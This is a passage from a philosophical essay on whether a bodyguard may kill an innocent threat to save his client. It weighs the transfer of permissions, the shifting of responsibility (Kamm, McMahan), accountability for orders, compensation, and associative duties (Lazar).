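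A rescuer must also use any less harmful means he has. If Client can save herself only by killing Threat with a ray gun, but Guard has a net that would catch Threat unharmed, Guard must use the net. He gets from Client the permission to favour her life, but he can't justify killing Threat on the grounds that she had no alternative.

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* also describes a society without a government, in which people buy protection from private agencies. An agency has only the powers that its clients transfer to it, so it may do only what some client could have permissibly done alone. If Client may not kill Threat, the agency may not either. Having many clients doesn't change this. If Threat is falling on one of an agency's ten thousand clients, the other 9,999 have no relevant permission to transfer, because their lives are not at stake. Nozick thought that innocent threats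 needed different principles from innocent bystanders, but he did not say what those principles were. His theory therefore explains how Client could pass a permission to Guard, but not whether Client has one.

Frowe's *Help!* (2026) rejects the assumption behind vesting, that the duty to rescue is limited by a prerogative to care more about our own interests than about other people's. On her agent-neutral account, its limits come from the limits of our duty to use ourselves as a means for the benefit of others. When you save yourself from drowning rather than two strangers, you are declining to serve as the means of saving them, and need not be giving your own life extra weight. If that is why you may save yourself, you have no weighting to pass on to the lifeguard, and she needs her own reason for letting the strangers drown, which an agreement could provide. In the well case, Frowe's view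 already permits any stranger to shoot, because it holds that Threat has a duty to bear most of the harm.

In the ethics of war, *Authorization and the Morality of War* (Lazar 2016) argues that when a community authorises people to fight for it, its members' reasons can transfer to the fighters. This makes a war more likely to be proportionate, and some wars may be proportionate only if a democracy fights them. Authorisation strengthens the case for fighting but is not always enough to justify it. Similarly, Client's request may give Guard a stronger reason to shoot than a stranger has, but Threat's right to life may still outweigh that reason.

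### Agents who sign contracts

Defenders of vesting might hope to borrow the law's long-standing rules for acting on someone else's behalf. If Client authorises Guard to buy her a car and he signs the papers, she owns the car and owes the price. Guard has exercised her power to make contracts. He needs no money or interest in cars, and he has no further part once the deal is done.

The difference is that a contract changes who owes what to whom, and Guard can make that change for Client only because the law recognises his authority. He can physically shoot somebody without any authority. He needs permission to harm an outsider, and the law of agency does not provide it. An agent who injures somebody on his principal's instructions is normally liable for the injury himself. Also, unlike the car dealer, who agreed to sell, Threat has not agreed to anything.

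Some philosophers think that proxies differ from ordinary helpers in a deeper way. Garcia-Godinez holds that the author of a proxy's action is the person who authorised it, not the person who performs it. If so, Guard's shot might count as Client's own killing, and the prerogative view permits Client to kill. But Garcia-Godinez also holds that whether a proxy's action counts as the principal's depends on the power the principal has given. The argument therefore has to show that Client can give Guard a power to kill before it can treat the killing as hers. It is a further question whether responsibility for the killing would also pass from Guard to Client.

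### Four versions of the well case

Suppose for now that Client may kill Threat and can pass that permission on to someone else. The person at the rim might be a guard she hired a year ago, a stranger she shouts to, a stranger she does not ask, or someone who finds her unconscious.

If the client hired Guard a year ago, he seems to have her permission to kill Threat. She had no such permission to give at the time, because Threat was not falling on anyone, but people can hand over permissions in advance, as when someone gives a relative authority over property she has yet to inherit. A more practical worry is that most people who hire bodyguards are thinking of kidnappers, so a promise to "protect the client from all threats" may not show that she wanted him to kill innocent people. Someone else may also have hired him, as when companies hire guards for executives or parents hire them for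 children. A company has no life of its own to favour, so the executive has to authorise the guard, for example by accepting his protection knowing what it involves.

Suppose that Client has no bodyguard and shouts "Shoot him!" to a hiker. The hiker gets the same permission that Guard has. He has made no promise, so he may refuse, but if he shoots, his lack of a contract doesn't count against him. Client's shout is better evidence of what she wants than a form she signed a year ago. Vesting therefore doesn't explain what is special about professionals, since it applies to anyone the victim asks.

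A hiker whom Client does not ask has no such permission, even if he knows she is about to shout. This is hard to believe, because it means he may not shoot at one moment but may half a second later, after two words from her. Words do often make that much difference. A surgeon may operate once the patient says yes, and a guest may come in once the host invites him. But in those cases the person who speaks is the one whose body or home it is. At the well, Client speaks, and Threat is the one who may then be killed.

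The hiker's permission shouldn't depend on whether Client would have asked him to act if she'd had time. Nearly every victim would ask, so almost every stranger would have the same permission, and there would be no difference between the two hikers.

If Client is unconscious, a professional does have an advantage. The authority Client gave Guard last year still stands, much as a power of attorney can be drafted to last after its maker loses capacity. The hiker has no such authority. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, compares rescuers to doctors who treat unconscious patients without asking. He argues that a rescuer needs only the absence of a valid refusal, since otherwise nobody could defend a sleeping person from attack. That argument works against a murderer, whom the hiker may already kill unless the victim objects. But the absence of an objection doesn't give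 the hiker a reason to favour Client over Threat.

Whether an unconscious client has a prerogative to pass on also depends on what the prerogative is for, which is disputed. If it exists so that morality is not too demanding on the person acting, she hardly has one, since nothing is being demanded of her. If it protects her stake in her own life, she has it even while unconscious, and Guard's permission could derive from hers.

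### If asking is enough

The prerogative view was attractive partly because it explained why a stranger's shot seems harder to justify than Client's. If Client can remove that difference by shouting, the explanation applies to few cases, because most victims who can shout will do so. The difference would remain mainly for victims who can't shout in time, such as those who are gagged or asleep.

One reply is to accept this. On this view, the stranger troubled people because he seemed to be choosing between two faultless people on his own initiative. Once Client asks, he is carrying out her choice. This reply has some force, but it fits badly with McMahan's case of the ten innocent attackers. Suppose the victim shouts to a disinterested third party to shoot all ten. If it still seems wrong for him to do so, her request has not given him her permission to kill.

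The drowning case raises a similar doubt. Suppose a woman on the beach has one lifebelt and has never met anyone in the water. You call out to her to save you, but the two strangers can call out too, and each has as strong a prerogative to favour themselves as you do. If a request were enough, she would have permission to favour each of the three of you, and it would be strange to conclude that she may throw the belt to whomever she likes. More plausibly, the requests don't change what she should do, which is save the two. For her to be permitted to save you instead, it seems that she must also have taken on your cause in particular.

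That suggests a stricter form of vesting, in which the proxy has to accept one person as principal, follow that person's instructions and stop acting as an impartial rescuer. A hired guard has usually done all of this, and a stranger who hears a shout usually has not. Being a professional then makes a difference again, because the guard is already committed to Client when Threat falls. But it's not clear why the commitment has to have lasted a year or be paid for. The hiker could call back "I'm with you" and mean it. If saying that makes him a proxy, the stricter account excludes few people who are willing to shoot. If it doesn't, a defender of the account has to explain what more a commitment needs, and why a commitment between two other people should cost Threat his protection.

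A supporter of the requirement could make it strict enough to exclude the hiker, for instance by requiring a long relationship of trust, but many bodyguards would then fail it too. Guards work in shifts, and an agency may send someone whom Client first meets on the morning of the fall.

### Two guards at the rim

Threat has the same prerogative as Client, so if she can pass hers on to Guard, he can pass his on to a guard of his own on the other side of the well. Threat's guard may then shoot Guard to save Threat, and Guard may shoot Threat's guard, since Guard is now defending his own life as well as Client's.

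Without guards, only one person dies. With two guards the number can rise to three:

| What happens | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Guard shoots Threat before anyone else fires | Threat |
| Threat's guard shoots Guard first | Guard and Client |
| Guard shoots Threat's guard, then Threat | Threat's guard and Threat |
| The guards kill each other | Both guards and Client |

Nobody in the table has done anything wrong, and on the vesting account every shot is permissible. Some philosophers find it paradoxical that two people could each be justified in trying to kill the other. Defenders of the prerogative reply that permissions can conflict without contradiction. Two people may each try to win the same race, and neither has a duty to let the other win. Permissions to kill each other would be contradictory only if one person had a duty not to resist, and the prerogative view imposes no such duty on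 Threat.

The reply addresses the logical problem but not the deaths. Client and Threat can't avoid being in conflict, because the wind has put one above the other, but their guards could both stay out of it. When Nozick's agencies disagree about which of two clients is in the right, they may fight, or they may find it cheaper to appoint a judge. A judge couldn't settle the case at the well, because Client and Threat are equally in the right. The two agencies could instead agree in advance to toss a coin, or to stand their guards down whenever innocent clients of theirs endanger each other. Clients might prefer such a deal, since none of them knows whether he will one day be at the bottom of a well or falling into one, but few would want to tell their own guard to stand down once the fall had started.

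Whether the guards are on equal terms depends on a dispute about people who pose justified threats. Suppose the one person on the side track in the trolley case is a workman who can stop the bystander from turning the trolley only by killing her. Quong thinks she is not liable, because she has a justification, but that the workman may still kill her to save his own life, at least when this doesn't prevent her from saving the five. McMahan thinks the workman may not kill her, though he may harmlessly jam the switch. On Quong's view, Threat may shoot Guard, and if vesting works, so may Threat's guard. On McMahan's view, if Guard had a justification, Threat's guard would be permitted to jam Guard's gun but not to shoot him.

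Uwe Steinhoff and David Rodin hold that someone who threatens unjust harm is liable even if he has a justification. On the prerogative view, Threat is not liable to be killed, so the harm Guard threatens is unjust. If Steinhoff and Rodin are right, Guard would therefore become liable by taking aim. Anyone could then shoot him without authority from Threat or anyone else, even though Guard would need Client's authority to kill Threat.

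A defender of vesting can fairly say that the problem exists before any guard arrives, since the prerogative already lets Client and Threat shoot at each other. But vesting brings in people who were safe, and it lets whoever can afford more guards bring in more of them. If Client has four guards and Threat has none, Threat is much more likely to die, although neither has a better claim to live.

### Refusing protection

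Suppose Client shouts up from the well that Guard must not shoot, perhaps because she is a pacifist or doesn't want a stranger to die for her. Philosophers have discussed such refusals mostly in cases where the attacker is a murderer. In one of Parry's cases, a man is sawing through the cable of a lift because he hates the person inside. A passer-by with a rifle could shoot him, but the victim refuses because he is deeply committed to non-violence. Many think the passer-by may not shoot, provided the victim is well informed, rational and not coerced.

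Fabre's account explains this easily, because a victim who refuses protection has not transferred her right. David Clark's *Refusing Protection* (2023), as the encyclopedia summarises it, offers a different explanation. On this view, the attacker is liable because of the victim's rights, which gives her a special power over him. She can restore his right not to be harmed by third parties by refusing protection. The rifleman would then wrong the man with the saw by shooting him.

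Parry thinks this is because people have a power to stop others from justifying actions by appeal to what is good for them, just as they can stop others from using their bodies or property. Someone can violate this power without touching the person. For example, Tony knows exactly what chocolate does to him and has chosen a shorter life with plenty of it. Out of concern for him, Sally buys up all the chocolate in his town. She has taken nothing that was his, but she has acted wrongly because, against his will, she used his welfare as her reason. In the same way, a rescuer may not count the victim's survival in favour of shooting once the victim has refused to be saved.

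This has surprising results for groups. Suppose a man is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside, and a rescuer can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Parry assumes that one may kill a bystander as a side effect of saving five people but not of saving four. If one of the five refuses to be saved, the rescuer may no longer count her life, so he may not throw the grenade. Parry thinks she has no duty to consent for the sake of the other four, though they may be furious.

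Several philosophers think it is unacceptable for refusals to block a rescue, because some members of a group would then decide whether the rest live. They think it is enough if one victim wants to be saved. In *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, Bowen defends giving weight to refusals. People can reasonably disagree about how much risk to run and whether an intervention would be better than doing nothing, so some principle has to combine their answers. He thinks a rescuer needs enough admissible good to justify the costs, including the costs to people who refused.

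If five of Guard's clients were at the bottom of the well and Threat was about to crush them all, saving them might justify killing Threat as the lesser evil, and Guard would not need a client to vest her permission in him. If four of them refused to be defended, then under Parry's principle only the fifth client's life would be weighed against Threat's, and the lesser-evil justification, Guard's strongest, would fail. He would then have to rely on the fifth client's own permission to kill. If she can vest it in him, he may shoot for her even though the other four refused.

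If Guard has only one client, her refusal of defence should count for more against killing Threat than against killing a murderer. Those who doubt that victims have the final say about murderers can point to reasons that do not belong to the victim. Lazar suggests that anyone may act to preserve the value of a victim's life, whatever she wants. Others think a rescuer may prevent a murder because it is bad in itself or bad for the murderer. These reasons do not favour killing Threat. His life has the same impersonal value as Client's, there is no crime to prevent, and landing on Client would not make him a worse person. On the prerogative view, only Client's special stake in her own life favoured shooting, and she has declined to have Guard act on it.

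Clark's explanation fits this case less well. On the prerogative view, Threat never lost his right to life, so Client's refusal cannot restore it. Clark's account would apply if Thomson were right that Threat is liable because he will violate Client's right. Client could then protect Threat by refusing, even though any stranger could permissibly have killed Threat before the refusal.

Client can also withdraw a permission she gave long ago. Suppose she told Guard when she hired him to ignore anything she shouted in an emergency, because she knows she panics. If she is now screaming incoherently, her refusal is probably not valid, and Guard can rely on her earlier instruction. If she calmly tells him that she has thought about it and would rather die than have him kill Threat, the earlier instruction should not count, and he no longer has her permission to shoot, though she may still owe him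 his fee.

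## Does responsibility for the killing move from the guard to the client?

Vesting fails if Client has no permission to kill Threat, or has one that only she can use. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), the American moral philosopher Frances Kamm proposes another way that acting for somebody else can matter. She argues that an agent can sometimes shift all responsibility for the bad effects of his act to his principal, the person for whom he acts, and she thinks this shift can affect whether his act is permissible. If she is right, perhaps Guard may shoot Threat on Client's orders even if Client ought not to shoot him herself.

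The word "responsibility" can blur the difference between a permission, an excuse and a shift of blame. If Guard has a permission, he does nothing wrong by shooting. An excuse would only lessen his blame for a wrong, and a shift of blame would make Client answer for it instead. Before he fires, Guard needs to know whether he may. Knowing that he would be excused, or that Client would be blamed, doesn't settle that unless Kamm is right that who is to blame affects what Guard may do.

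### Jim and the Captain

Kamm starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim, a traveller in South America, finds an army captain about to execute twenty innocent captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one, and all twenty beg Jim to accept. Several facts count in favour of accepting. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, he has consented, and until Jim picks someone, the offer improves every captive's chance of surviving. Kamm asks whether it also matters that the idea came from the captain.

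Kamm compares two versions in which the captives have no chance to consent. In Offer, the Captain makes his proposal as before. In Scan, Jim watches from a distance with an infallible brain scanner, learns that the Captain will release nineteen captives if someone else kills one first, and shoots unasked. Kamm thinks that some responsibility for the death stays with Jim in Scan, but that in Offer it all moves to the Captain, because he set up the choice and Jim acts as his substitute. By responsibility she means both blame and liability to criticism, punishment or demands for compensation. In Offer, Jim still causes the death and is capable of moral choice, but Kamm concludes that the killing is "more permissible" there than in Scan. It can therefore be better, on her view, to collaborate with an evil man than to act on one's own initiative.

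Kamm's other example, a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant on the landlord's instructions, is closer to a bodyguard's job. Kamm thinks that if the lawyer may act as the landlord's agent in this way, the landlord alone is to blame for the hardship. She adds that a landlord has a right to do some things that are wrong, so the lawyer may do as an agent what nobody, including the landlord, ought to do on their own account.

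### Who is to blame

In *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency* (2010), McMahan rejects both of Kamm's claims. The article appeared in a symposium on her book, where Kamm replied to him and two other critics in *Substitution, Subordination, and Responsibility* (2010).

McMahan first challenges the claim that blame moves. Kamm says that the Captain is responsible for creating the chance to save nineteen people, and infers that he alone is responsible for the killing. McMahan points out that "responsible" has a different meaning in each statement. The Captain is responsible for the chance in the sense that he deliberately created it, but it doesn't follow that he carries all the blame for what Jim does with it. The only principle Kamm gives to connect the two is that blame goes to whoever initiates the "lethal plot".

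That test gives no clear answer when both men contribute. After using the scanner, Jim might mutter to himself about whether to kill a captive, and the Captain might make the offer only because he overheard. Jim might know that the Captain enjoys forcing people into dreadful choices, and prompt the offer by remarking that such an offer would be awkward for somebody. Or the Captain might say in Jim's hearing that he would release the others if only someone would shoot one, much as Henry II asked in front of his knights whether anyone would rid him of Thomas Becket. McMahan suspects that any rule precise enough to sort these cases would look arbitrary. The same problem would arise at the well if Guard called down "Shall I shoot?" and Client only nodded.

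McMahan also finds it hard to believe that the Captain can decide where the blame falls. If Kamm is right, a Captain who knows about the scan could withhold his offer until Jim felt compelled to propose the killing himself. Jim would then share the blame, even though the same man would die for the same reason.

McMahan thinks that Jim deserves no blame in either version. Suppose Jim is a foreign spy who cannot reveal himself, so the Captain cannot make him an offer. McMahan thinks that this Jim is required to shoot one captive. If he does so only to save as many as he can, nobody has grounds to blame him, punish him or make him compensate the victim's relatives. The relatives deserve compensation, but not from Jim. On this view, Jim is blameless because he did the right thing, whether or not anyone invited him to.

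### Whether an order makes the killing permissible

McMahan treats permissibility separately, because many people believe that an act can become acceptable if someone else will answer for it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, some volunteers overcame their reluctance to do what they believed would seriously harm an innocent person when the experimenter told them that he would be responsible. Military commanders sometimes persuade themselves that they may attack a civilian area because whoever first fired weapons from it will be responsible for the deaths. McMahan suspects bad faith in such reasoning, and observes that scientists have no special expertise in locating moral responsibility. Client has none either, so if Guard hesitates and she shouts that she will take responsibility, she hasn't told him anything about whether he may shoot.

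McMahan's main argument is that the Captain's offer gives Jim no additional reason to kill and removes no objection to killing. He illustrates this with a cheaper scanner. It shows that the Captain will release nineteen captives if someone kills one now, and that he will probably make an offer if Jim approaches him. It also shows that he is growing irritable, so his terms may get worse. If Jim can avoid responsibility only by receiving an offer, he has a reason to seek one, even at the risk of having to kill two or more people instead of one. McMahan sees no reason to take that risk.

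Suppose Guard faces a similar choice. He can fire immediately and knock Threat onto a ledge, breaking his legs, or he can wait a second for Client's order, after which he can save her only by killing Threat with the ray gun. He plainly shouldn't wait. If an order relieved him of responsibility for the killing, he would have at least some reason to wait.

McMahan also imagines that Jim knows twenty people will die unless he kills one of them, but doesn't know what threatens them. McMahan thinks Jim may kill one if the threat is natural. Nobody believes that preventing murders matters less than preventing natural deaths, so Jim may also kill one if the threat is a murderous captain. The captain's offer cannot make the killing more permissible, because it is already permissible without the offer.

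A defender of Kamm could reply that a killing is "more permissible" when it has to do less good to be justified. Perhaps Jim may act on the scan to save nineteen people, but needs an invitation if he would save only two. McMahan's examples, where killing one person saves many, don't rule this out. But for Guard, Client's order would have to do far more than reduce the amount of good required. Jim saves nineteen people by killing a man who would have died anyway, whereas Guard saves one person by killing Threat, who would otherwise have lived and hasn't consented.

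### The lawyer's excuse

The lawyer resembles Guard more closely than Jim does, because neither the eviction nor Guard's killing serves a greater good. McMahan agrees that people don't blame the lawyer, but he thinks they are excusing a wrongful act. In his view, the lawyer is excused because he was entitled to take on a professional role that requires him to act this way. The landlord's right to do wrong doesn't change this. It is a right not to be prevented from evicting the tenant, and he can pass that right on to the lawyer. But he has no permission to evict that he could pass on, since a permission to do what is impermissible would be a contradiction.

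Guard does not even have a right against interference. People may have a right not to be stopped from using their property badly, but nobody has a right not to be stopped from wrongfully killing an innocent person. If Client may not kill Threat, Threat's friends may stop her, and they may stop Guard too.

The lawyer's excuse also fits Guard badly. If Guard's job excused him as fully as the lawyer's job excuses the lawyer, he would not be liable to defensive force at all, but McMahan's account of liability seems to imply that he is. It is hard to believe that Guard's job makes it wrong for Threat's friends to shoot him in Threat's defense.

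Kamm's claim that the blame shifts from the lawyer to the landlord also depends on whether the lawyer may permissibly act as his agent in this capacity. To apply the claim to Guard, we would first have to show that a bodyguard may act as an agent for killing innocent people, which is what we wanted to find out. Whether a professional role such as an executioner's could make this permissible is a separate question.

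Shifting the blame from Guard to Client also has strange results, whether or not Client may kill Threat. If she may, she does nothing wrong by ordering the killing, so there is no blame to shift. If she may not, her terror probably excuses her. If all the blame then moved to her, nobody would be to blame for Threat's death, even though Guard was calm when he shot Threat.

### When one person decides and another acts

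More plausibly, Client's order makes her answerable to Threat as well, and leaves Guard as answerable as before. People often talk as if responsibility were a fixed quantity, so that a bigger share for one person leaves less for another. Philosophers call this the pie fallacy. Ludwig (2025), in *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*, describes ten men who beat another man to death, where each man's blows are necessary but not enough alone. Each is as responsible as if he had killed the man himself, and someone who recruits helpers for a murder is no less responsible for it.

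Bazargan-Forward's *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022) presents a theory of what a person who gives orders is accountable for. Acting involves deciding what to do and doing it, and he thinks two people can divide these functions between them. He says in *Individual Accountability for Cooperatively Committed Wrongs* that we do this routinely, through promises, requests, demands and shared action. He calls the person who decides the deliberator and the person who carries out the decision the executor.

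In one of his cases, an Olympic athlete called Contender hires Goon to maim her rival, Victim. Goon's promise gives him what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a protected reason, which combines a reason to do as he promised with a reason to disregard most considerations against it. Contender now does the practical reasoning for both of them, so her motive determines the purpose of the assault, even if Goon doesn't know it. She is therefore accountable for the assault's wrongful purpose. Blomberg's *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (2024) criticises the theory but accepts that Victim has to "look through" Goon to Contender to learn the reason for the attack.

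None of this reduces Goon's accountability for maiming Victim. His protected reason explains how he came to act for Contender's purpose, but it doesn't make the maiming permissible. Contender's authority makes her accountable for the purpose. She is also accountable for the assault, but only in the ordinary way, because she caused it by hiring him. Guard therefore can't say that weighing Threat's life was Client's job, just as Goon can't say that weighing the harm to Victim was Contender's.

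The theory supports a weaker objection to Client than to Contender, because Client's purpose is to stay alive, which is not wrong. If she acts wrongly, it is by having an innocent person killed so that she can survive. Threat's family could blame her for the ordinary reason that she told Guard to shoot.

The case would be different if Client recognised Threat as a business rival and was pleased to have a pretext for killing him. Guard might shoot only to save her, but on Bazargan-Forward's theory his shot would also have her purpose. As a result, according to *Divided Agency, Manipulation, and Regret* (2024), the decider's reasons bear on whether the person carrying out the decision may act, and on what the act reveals about that person's character. In *Reasons and Luck*, Bernstein discusses Bazargan-Forward's example of a business owner who wants to promote men rather than women. A manager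 promotes a man purely on merit, yet the owner's sexist purpose can make the promotion wrong. Bernstein objects that the manager is merely unlucky in his employer. She adds that the theory would condemn a woman who joins a sexist firm to reform it and promotes deserving women, if the firm only wants to look fair. If Bazargan-Forward is right, working for someone else can make Guard's position worse, the opposite of what Kamm hoped to show.

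Blomberg objects that a promise is not enough to give one person's act another person's purpose. Suppose Goon promises Contender that he will maim Victim, forgets the deal, and later maims her because she insulted him in the street, without realising who she is. Bazargan-Forward thinks the assault still has Contender's purpose, because the promise is still in force. Blomberg disagrees, because Contender's reasons played no part in what Goon did. He compares Goon to someone who decides to go to the gym to sleep better, but forgets. If that person goes a week later because a poster made him want a six-pack, he isn't exercising in order to sleep better.

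The disagreement matters if a bodyguard has a private grudge. Suppose Guard recognises Threat as an old enemy and shoots him out of hatred, without thinking of Client. Guard has saved her life and fulfilled his contract, but Blomberg's view seems right in this case. Client may be accountable for what she asked Guard to do, but her wish to survive doesn't explain why Threat died.

Blame can also fall on one person alone. In another of Ludwig's examples, Adrian carefully chooses Blair to manage his money, and she secretly invests it in a protection racket. Although the investment is Adrian's, Blair is to blame because he relied on her to stay within moral limits. Likewise, a client who chose her guard carefully is not to blame if he needlessly shoots someone he could have caught in a net. Ludwig thinks that people in some other roles are protected from blame because they depend on what others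 decide. The officers who shot Jean Charles de Menezes could offer a similar defence, since they relied on colleagues to identify him, but Guard can't, because he saw the fall himself.

### Compensating Threat's family

The person who owes compensation is not always the person to blame. A dog's owner may have to pay for the damage it does, and an employer for an employee's negligence, although neither did the harm. So a security company's payment to Threat's family would not show that Guard was blameless.

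As with the drugged driver's family, whether Threat's family has a claim to compensation depends first on whether Threat kept his right to life. He kept it on the prerogative view but not on Thomson's, and the claim is stronger if McMahan is right that the killing is wrong. In Jim's case the Captain should pay, and in the drugged driver's case the villain who injected him should. At the well, only the wind caused the threat, so Client and Guard are the only people left who could pay.

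Garcia-Godinez (2026) argues in *Proxy Responsibility* that a principal and proxy normally share the blame for a wrong they bring about together. But the principal should compensate outsiders if the proxy stayed within his authority, and the proxy should if he exceeded it. So if Client told Guard to shoot only as a last resort, and Guard shot instead of using a net at his feet, Guard should pay.

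But the rule applies only if the principal could validly authorise the act. Garcia-Godinez says that if he ordered Brian to kill Scott, Brian would not be his proxy. So if Client may not kill Threat, the rule doesn't make her responsible, although she gave the order. Even if she may kill Threat, it is unclear whether the rule would apply, because Garcia-Godinez treats vesting a personal permission in someone else as a different relationship from proxy agency.

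A simpler answer is that Client should normally be the first to compensate Threat's family, because she ordered the shooting, which saved her life. Ludwig allows that a person can owe restitution for harm done in her name even if she is not to blame, which could cover a client who was unconscious when Guard fired. Guard should pay if she can't. A clause in their contract might entitle him to recover the money from her, but it could not cancel his debt to the family. If she had forbidden him to shoot, the debt would be his alone.

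### Refusing the order

McMahan thinks the lawyer's contract doesn't justify the eviction to the tenant, because it may not outweigh the reason against evicting him and because the lawyer can resign. If the landlord has paid in advance for services that include the eviction, the lawyer should return the money. The landlord then has no justified complaint, since he can't hold someone to a commitment to do what is impermissible. Likewise, if killing Threat is wrong, Guard may refuse to do it and ought to.

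Guard's refusal harms Client more than a lawyer's refusal harms the landlord. The landlord can look for another lawyer, but Client can't find another guard while Threat is falling. If the killing is wrong, though, another guard ought to refuse too, so she hasn't lost any protection she was entitled to. She could reasonably complain if Guard had always known that he would refuse and never told her, because she might have stayed away from the well if she had known.

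Ludwig distinguishes the duties of a role from moral duties. An official whose job is to torture prisoners has a moral duty not to do it. In organisations with decent purposes, people rely on one another to do their work, and this gives them a moral duty to do it unless something more urgent overrides it. Guard has such a duty to protect Client. He should shout a warning, throw down a rope or use a net if he has one, even if he will not kill for her.

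If the killing is permissible, Guard has less freedom than the hiker to refuse. He took Client's money to protect her life, and she may have gone near the well only because he was with her.

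## Can a contract to protect outweigh the other person's right to life?

A defender of bodyguards might argue that Guard's duty to Client does more than limit his freedom to refuse. Perhaps a duty to protect someone can be weighty enough to permit a killing that would otherwise be wrong.

### Promises to do wrong

Suppose a man pays an assassin to murder his business partner, and the assassin takes the money but loses his nerve. The assassin may owe the man a refund, but he hasn't wronged him by letting the partner live. Lazar (2009), in *Do Associative Duties Really Not Matter?*, holds that a promise to murder somebody gives the person who made it no reason to keep it, not even a weak reason that the victim's rights outweigh. People make promises by an act of will, and the duties they already have limit what they can bind themselves to do.

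The theory of promising in Cordelli's *The wrong of mercenarism* (2023) suggests another explanation. On this theory, someone who makes a promise hands over a decision that used to be his own. If you promise to buy a friend a book, your friend now has the right to decide whether you buy it. Guard can likewise give Client the right to decide where he spends his working day. But if Guard had no right to kill Threat before he signed, the contract can't give Client the right to decide whether Guard kills him.

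Unlike the assassin, Guard promised to protect Client, not to kill anybody. That promise is valid, and he would wrong her by playing cards while Threat fell. But it covers only permissible means of protecting her. A taxi driver who promises to get a passenger to the airport by noon has a duty to hurry, but the promise doesn't permit him to run over a pedestrian to get there on time. A clause requiring Guard to kill innocent people who endanger Client would be as void as the assassin's agreement, unless something else made the killing permissible.

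The comparison with the assassin is imperfect, though. The partner's death would save nobody, so the promise is the only reason to kill him. At the well, Guard already has a reason to save Client, as anyone would, because her life matters. It would be enough for the contract to strengthen that reason.

### Lazar's three meteors

People owe general duties to everyone and special duties only to particular people. Scheffler's *Families, Nations, and Strangers* (1995) lists several kinds of special duty, including contractual duties, which come from promises and agreements, and associative duties, which come from belonging to a family, friendship or other group. Scheffler notes that common sense treats the duty to help an associate as stronger than the duty to help a stranger. On this view, a woman must sacrifice more for her brother than for a stranger, and if both need the same help, she may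 have to help her brother first. More controversially, some people think she may harm a third person, or damage his property, for her brother's sake when she could not do so for a stranger.

Guard's contract plausibly requires him to run some risks for Client and to rescue her first. To justify shooting Threat, the contract must also outweigh Threat's right to life, which is more controversial. Most philosophers deny that even family ties can override a serious duty not to harm people, but Lazar (2013) argues in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* that they can.

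Lazar writes about soldiers, but his problem resembles Guard's. He thinks many soldiers, even on the unjust side of a war, contribute too little to the threat or bear too little responsibility for it to be liable to be killed. Nobody can fight a war without killing such people, so if any war is justified, something must sometimes outweigh their right to life. Lazar proposes that part of the answer is the duty to protect the people we love. A valuable relationship, he says, amplifies the duties we would have anyway. It makes them more stringent, so we must make greater sacrifices to fulfil them, and graver, so they weigh more against other moral considerations.

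He defends the claim about gravity with three cases in which a woman has a missile launcher that can deflect meteors:

1. A meteor will kill five people. If she deflects it, it will kill one other person.
2. One meteor is heading for five people and another for her daughter. She has a single missile, and the meteor she deflects will land in an empty field.
3. A meteor is heading for her daughter. If she deflects it, it will kill a stranger.

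Lazar thinks a mother ought to deflect a meteor from five people even if it will kill one stranger, and ought to save her daughter rather than five other people. If saving five outweighs not killing one, and saving her daughter outweighs saving five, then saving her daughter outweighs not killing one. So she ought to deflect the meteor from her daughter too, although it will kill the stranger. Lazar illustrates this with arbitrary numbers, in which her reasons not to kill one person come to 1,000, her reasons to save five people come to 1,050 (210 each), and her reasons to save her daughter come to 1,100.

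A critic can accept Lazar's verdict on the second case and still reject his conclusion. Perhaps the mother may save her daughter because losing a child is too much to ask of anyone, not because her duty to her daughter outweighs her duty to the five. Lazar admits that this kind of permission doesn't carry over to killing. Someone may save her own life rather than the lives of ten strangers, and she may kill two people as a side effect of saving ten, but it doesn't follow that she may kill two people to save herself. He replies that the mother's permission depends on what she owes her daughter as well as on what she stands to lose.

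The second case is much less convincing if we replace the daughter with a client. Guard would not suffer a loss like the mother's, so any permission to leave five people to die would have to rest entirely on his duty, and it is hard to believe that a fee could make a duty that strong. Lazar also argues that if a person may kill to save her own life, and would give her life for her daughter's, then she may kill to save her daughter, since losing her daughter would be at least as bad for her as dying. This argument would cover few bodyguards, because even one who is willing to die for a client is unlikely to find losing that client as bad as death.

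### Redirecting a meteor and firing a gun

McMahan, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, doubts that the argument covers much killing even by parents. In Lazar's cases, the woman redirects a danger that already exists, as the bystander does with the trolley. Philippa Foot, who invented the trolley case, contrasted it with one in which doctors can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill another patient. Turning the trolley seems permissible and releasing the gas does not. Thomson explained this difference by saying that the doctors create a new threat. McMahan thinks the mother may not save her child by setting off a bomb that destroys the meteor and kills a bystander. Guard's gun is also a new threat, and he aims it at Threat, whereas the mother only foresees that the meteor will hit the stranger.

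Lazar, in *A Reply to McMahan*, answers that intention is only one of several things that affect how wrong it is to kill an innocent person, and that associative duties can justify the less wrongful kinds of killing. He thinks killing is also worse when it uses the victim than when it removes an obstacle, when the victim is more likely to be innocent, and when the victim is defenceless or has not chosen to run the risk. These factors explain why he thinks soldiers may kill other soldiers to protect their families but may not attack civilians.

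Only one of Lazar's considerations helps Guard. Killing Threat doesn't use him, because his presence brings Client no benefit. But Guard knows that Threat is innocent, and Threat can't defend himself and didn't choose to fall. The drugged driver is slightly less helpless because he is inside a truck, but Guard knows that he is innocent too. On Lazar's account, then, killing either man is harder to justify than killing a typical enemy soldier. McMahan rejects the point about defencelessness because it implies that shooting a soldier from a safe distance is worse than killing him in close combat. Even without that point, Guard would still be killing someone he knows to be innocent.

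McMahan allows that a parent may be permitted to do more to defend a child than the child could do for himself. If so, special duties could permit killings that vesting could not, because a proxy gets no more permission than the person who appoints him. But McMahan thinks this is plausible, if at all, only for the closest ties, such as parent and child. He doubts that it extends to neighbours, and a newly hired bodyguard knows his client less well than most people know their neighbours.

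### Whether a paid relationship is close enough

Lazar lists what makes close relationships worth protecting. They bring joy and comfort, and the people in them understand each other through shared experiences and openness, and make sacrifices for each other. A bodyguard who has worked for someone for ten years may have some of this with her. He has sat through her family's quarrels and has perhaps taken a punch for her. But the understanding is often one-sided, since he knows where her children go to school and she may not know that he has children.

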